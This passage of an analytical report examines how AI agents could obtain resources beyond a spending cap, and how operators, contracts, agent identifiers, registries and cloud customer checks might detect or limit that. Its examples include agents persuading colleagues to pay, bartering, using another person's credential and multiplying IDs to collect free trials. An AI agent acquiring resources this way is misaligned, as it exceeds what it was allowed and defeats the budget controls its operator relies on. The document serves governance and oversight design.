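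A contract is much less useful for monitoring gifts to outside wallets, barter, and payments that an agent persuades others to make. The blockchain shows that a wallet received $500, and a card statement shows that someone bought a subscription, but neither shows that an agent benefited. Refusing transfers to every unidentified wallet would stop some of these gifts, but also many lawful payments. Barter through a platform is somewhat easier to monitor, since a reporting duty could cover the platform's accounts.

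### How many honest users a filter blocks

The fifth condition depends on both how common abuse is and how good the filter is. Lin and Wang claim that Radar predicts abuse of free trials "with 90% accuracy". They don't define accuracy, so we will assume for now that Radar blocks 90% of abusers (its sensitivity) and lets through 90% of legitimate users (its specificity).

If one sign-up in six is abusive, then out of 6,000 sign-ups, 1,000 come from abusers and 5,000 from legitimate users. Radar blocks 900 of the abusers and 500 of the legitimate users. The share of blocked sign-ups that are legitimate is

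500 ÷ (900 + 500) = 36%.

The same filter does worse where abuse is rarer. These figures are for a million sign-ups:

| Abusive sign-ups | Abusers blocked | Legitimate users blocked | Legitimate share of blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 6 | 150,000 | 83,333 | 36% |
| 7% | 63,000 | 93,000 | 60% |
| 1 in 60 | 15,000 | 98,333 | 87% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 99,990 | 99.9% |

The second row uses Sands's earlier estimate from Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent-native World*. The third row is a guess for a provider with less attempted abuse. Lin and Wang report ten times as much attempted abuse at start-ups with self-service sign-up and direct access for software as at AI companies that sell to large businesses, so a rate of one in 60 seems possible at some of those companies.

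The last row is closer to the problem of finding agents that collect free allowances without being told to. Nobody has documented such an agent, so the true rate could be very low. A provider that used this filter to block them would turn away about 1,100 legitimate users for each agent it caught.

In *Stop abuse across the customer lifecycle*, Stripe has since claimed a better figure of 95% precision in blocking fraudulent trials, meaning 5% of its blocks are mistakes. With one abuser in every six users, a filter that caught 90% of abusers would have to wrongly block fewer than 1% of legitimate users to reach that precision.

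The two claims could both be true if accuracy means the share of all decisions that are right. For example, if Radar blocked only 422 of the 1,000 abusers and 22 of the 5,000 legitimate users, its precision would be 95%. It would make the right decision on 5,400 of the 6,000 sign-ups, or 90%, compared with 83% for a filter that blocked nobody. On the same page, Stripe claims a 42% fall in fraudulent trials, which matches the share of abusers blocked in this calculation. This may be a coincidence, since Stripe doesn't explain how it measured any of these figures and the one in six refers to sign-ups, not trials. But if the calculation is right, Radar rarely blocks honest users and misses more than half of the abusers.

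Stripe reported blocking 3.3 million sign-ups in a month. If 5% of them were legitimate, it wrongly blocked 165,000, compared with about 1.2 million if 36% were.

Precision also falls as abuse becomes rarer. If a filter has 95% precision when one in six users is an abuser, about 99% of the users it blocks would be innocent when only one in 10,000 is.

Monitoring probably flags honest agents by mistake more often than honest people. Stripe's guide to free trial abuse says that fraudulent users are more likely to call a service's API immediately, without using its graphical interface. Agents also do this in normal use. The guide advises providers to ask for false-positive rates by type of user, and agents should be one of those types.

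A provider doesn't have to block everyone that a filter flags. The guide suggests that the provider first collect signals for two to four weeks without acting on them, to measure how much abuse it gets. It can then ask only the riskiest sign-ups, perhaps 8%, to verify a phone number. Verifying takes a wrongly flagged person a minute. An agent without a phone number loses access unless its operator helps, which may be what the provider wants.

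### A ledger of value received

An operator can do more about uncapped value by keeping a ledger that records the market price of everything the agent obtains, even if nobody paid for it. Here is an invented one-month ledger for an agent with a $100 cap. The first entry is an ordinary purchase, and the others cover the six channels.

| Date | Channel | What the agent obtained | Market price | Paid under the cap | Uncapped value | Evidence |
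| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March | Purchase | Hosting | $60 | $60 | $0 | Receipt |
| 3 March | Trade credit | Dataset, payable in April | $80 | $0 | $80 | Order and invoice |
| 8 March | Promotional credit | Computing | $40 | $0 | $40 | Provider's usage page |
| 12 March | Donation | Domain name bought with a gift of stablecoins | $15 | $0 | $15 | Wallet record |
| 15 March | Persuasion | Subscription that a colleague bought | $50 | $0 | $50 | Colleague's receipt |
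| 20 March | Barter | 100 hours of server time, in return for a program | $200 | $0 | $200 | Emails and server log |
| 26 March | Credentials | Model time on another colleague's key | $300 | $0 | $300 | Key owner's bill |
| Total | | | $745 | $60 | $685 | |

According to the payment record, the agent spent only 60% of its budget, but the ledger shows that it obtained resources worth more than seven times its cap.

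The operator counts credits and cash gifts only when the agent uses them, and lists unused balances separately. When the operator pays the dataset invoice in April, it records a payment of $80 and an uncapped value of minus $80. For barter, the operator also records what the agent gave away.

The agent shouldn't write its own ledger entries. Software can take most of them from providers' usage pages if each agent has its own account or key. The operator also needs to find resources that nobody entered, which it can do by comparing the ledger with measured consumption. If the agent's logs show 50 million tokens of model use and the ledger accounts for 35 million, the other 15 million came from an unrecorded source. The comparison works only on systems that the operator can measure, so it would miss a copy of the agent on a stranger's server.

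A ledger like this would probably have helped METR, because the theft would have appeared in it as an extra $28,600 a day.

Recording an $8 trial isn't worth ten minutes of bookkeeping, so an operator could enter small allowances as one monthly estimate. A ledger only works as a cap if the operator checks the running total before the agent uses something, which is practical for a metered service but much less so for a favour.

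### "Payments" or "value received"

Suppose that a client hires an operator and wants a limit in the contract. The simplest version restricts payments:

*The agent may pay no more than $100 in a calendar month through the accounts listed below.*

An auditor can check this by adding up the statements. The agent in the ledger complies, having paid $60. The client could instead restrict what the agent gets:

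*The agent may receive no more than $100 of value in a calendar month.*

This limit covers every channel, and the agent in the ledger has clearly broken it. But in a closer case, two auditors could easily disagree. One might value the server time at the advertised $2 an hour and the other at almost nothing, because the server would otherwise have been idle. The wording also seems to include free software, so an agent could break the limit by downloading an open-source database that replaces an expensive commercial one.

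Courts can value things that nobody paid for, and the tax rules on barter require such valuations. A court could therefore apply the second clause after a transaction, using expert evidence. Software couldn't apply it in advance, because it can't refuse a transaction over a price that experts would dispute. An operator trying to comply couldn't be sure whether it was doing so either.

A workable clause would count what has a published price and require permission for the rest:

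*In a calendar month, the agent's payments, new commitments and use of metered services, at their published price, may not exceed $100 in total. Each item counts once. The agent may not accept gifts, ask others to pay, barter, or use another person's credential without the client's written approval. The operator must record every such item within one day. Software and information that are free to everyone do not count.*

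In the example month, the hosting, the dataset and the promotional credit alone total $180, so the auditor can find a breach without valuing anything that is hard to price. For gifts and barter, the auditor only has to check whether the client approved them. The approval has to come from the client, because an operator who wanted the cap exceeded would approve everything. An operator could still hide a gift, but that would now breach the contract, and a client who found out would have a much simpler case.

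Some of this checking could happen before a sale. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a public registry that states what each agent may do, such as commit its owner to obligations of up to $10,000. A supplier would check the registry before accepting an order, and the order would fail if it exceeded the agent's authority.

A registry that let suppliers see an agent's spending limit would settle most arguments about apparent authority. It wouldn't stop the agent from accepting gifts or free trials, because the limit applies only to obligations and these create none. The registry would need to keep a running total, because orders that are each within the limit can add up to a large sum across suppliers.

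### Agent identifiers

Better identification could help where outsiders have a record but can't link it to an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three tools. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent. Identity binding links that copy, or its actions, to a person or company. A certificate contains a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use.

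In the barter example, the agent would show its ID to the hosting firm, which would store it with the record of the 100 free hours. The firm wouldn't need to know the operator's name, but a trusted intermediary could reveal it if a dispute arose.

Chan and colleagues point out that an access token works at only one service, so it can't connect an agent's activity across providers or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that a version tag may not distinguish two agents from the same release, and recommends cryptographic identifiers that are unique everywhere without a central issuer.

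Unique IDs don't limit each agent to one. If anyone can generate an ID, an agent can generate a thousand and collect a thousand free trials. Preventing that requires binding IDs to verified people or companies.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) pairs identifiers with credentials that have a defined scope, expire, and can't pass from one agent to another. It also calls for organisations to decide what happens to a credential when an agent keeps running after the session in which someone authorised it. These rules would make it harder for an agent to use a key it found, if providers rejected keys that didn't match the agent's ID.

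Identifiers would do little about payments that an agent persuades people to make. When a colleague buys a subscription for the agent with their own card, the seller deals with a person and has no agent to identify. Identifiers would also do little about gifts, because an agent with an identified wallet could give donors the address of a different wallet.

Certificates are only as reliable as their issuers. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A certificate that an agent "stays within its cap" could be similarly unreliable if operators paid for it and nobody tested the claim.

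### Registration

Registration adds an official list of agents and the people responsible for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's two-tier proposal. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier. Standard registration also records its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and how independently it acts. In return, the deployer receives legal protections. The European Union already requires registration, but only by providers of certain high-risk AI systems.

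Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. Deceptive agents could present false credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with, since checking costs money and may lose them a sale. A hosting firm that gets cheap code from an anonymous agent has this incentive not to check. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to register before taking significant actions, and require businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm.

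Their registry is part of a larger plan for "A-corps", companies that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and apply for loans. Sellers of computing power would have legal protection when they dealt with an A-corp but not when they dealt with an unregistered agent, so many sellers would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Gifts to outside wallets would then be less useful even if nobody detected them, because the agent would struggle to spend the money.

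The plan could also widen some channels. An agent that can borrow and own property through a company has more ways to gain resources than one that can only use its operator's card. The registry would make those resources easier to trace but wouldn't necessarily limit their amount.

Some sellers would remain outside any such system. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", because agents can move between hosts and pay from their own wallets. Reducing prevalence would still help protect an operator's budget, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears a single agent that nobody can stop.

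### Customer checks by cloud providers

Almost everything an agent does needs computing power, so cloud providers are an obvious place to check who is running it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that providers could keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. The proposal is modelled on "know your customer" rules, which require banks to identify clients and report suspicious activity.

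Most proposals are aimed at customers much larger than an agent with a $100 cap. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests starting at the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which it says cost an estimated $50 million. The $600,000 theft of METR's key was 1.2% of that. The proposal also leaves open how to treat the computing used to run finished models, which is most of what agents use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise applies its checks only above set thresholds.

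A rule proposed in January 2024 by BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, would have reached smaller accounts. It would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, and would have covered free and trial offerings too, according to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024). Its main purpose was to verify foreign customers (Justia, 2024), but a provider can hardly tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025.

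Congress has considered related measures, also focused on foreigners. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the bill would extend export controls to foreigners' use of controlled technology through the cloud. Crowell & Moring, in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), expected companies to need more customer verification, but the bill still had to pass the Senate. A draft House text from the same month, *Know Your Customer Rules for U.S. Cloud Computing Companies* (2026), would make providers verify foreign customers to find out who is training AI models in US data centres.

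If providers verified every customer's identity, multi-account abuse would become much harder, because each new account would need another verified person. A check at sign-up wouldn't stop someone from using a stolen key, since the key's owner would already have passed it.

### Privacy, cost and exclusion

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents businesses, called customer checks costly, hard on small firms and ineffective against large-scale abuse of cloud services. Banks' experience supports the complaint about cost. US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI*. The paper argues, however, that a high threshold would limit the checks to a few customers, who could afford the cost.

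Checking every sign-up can cost a provider more than it saves when accounts are small. If one sign-up in six is abusive and each abusive trial costs the provider $8, a perfect check saves an average of $1.33 per sign-up. At $25 a trial, it saves $4.17. A provider that pays more than the average saving for each check would do better to check only the sign-ups that look risky.

A legal duty could force providers to check anyway, but it would need enforcement. *Oversight for Frontier AI* recounts that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

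Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. A leaked log of an agent's activity could also show attackers which agents are worth robbing. Arbel and colleagues answer with the example of a credit card, where the shop learns that the card is valid but the bank withholds the customer's name unless a legal process requires disclosure. This protects people from the shops, but whoever holds the names becomes a more attractive target for thieves and has to decide which requests for them to grant.

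Checks can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong, including some who lack suitable documents or use virtual cards for good reasons. Arbel and colleagues offer a lighter version of their scheme that applies only to high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. A cloud provider could similarly let customers use a small amount of its services without identifying themselves.

Small exemptions add up, however. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts, and Congress made this a crime. An agent could split its use among providers in the same way. Providers could prevent this by comparing customer records, but they would have to share information about the people whose privacy the exemption protects.
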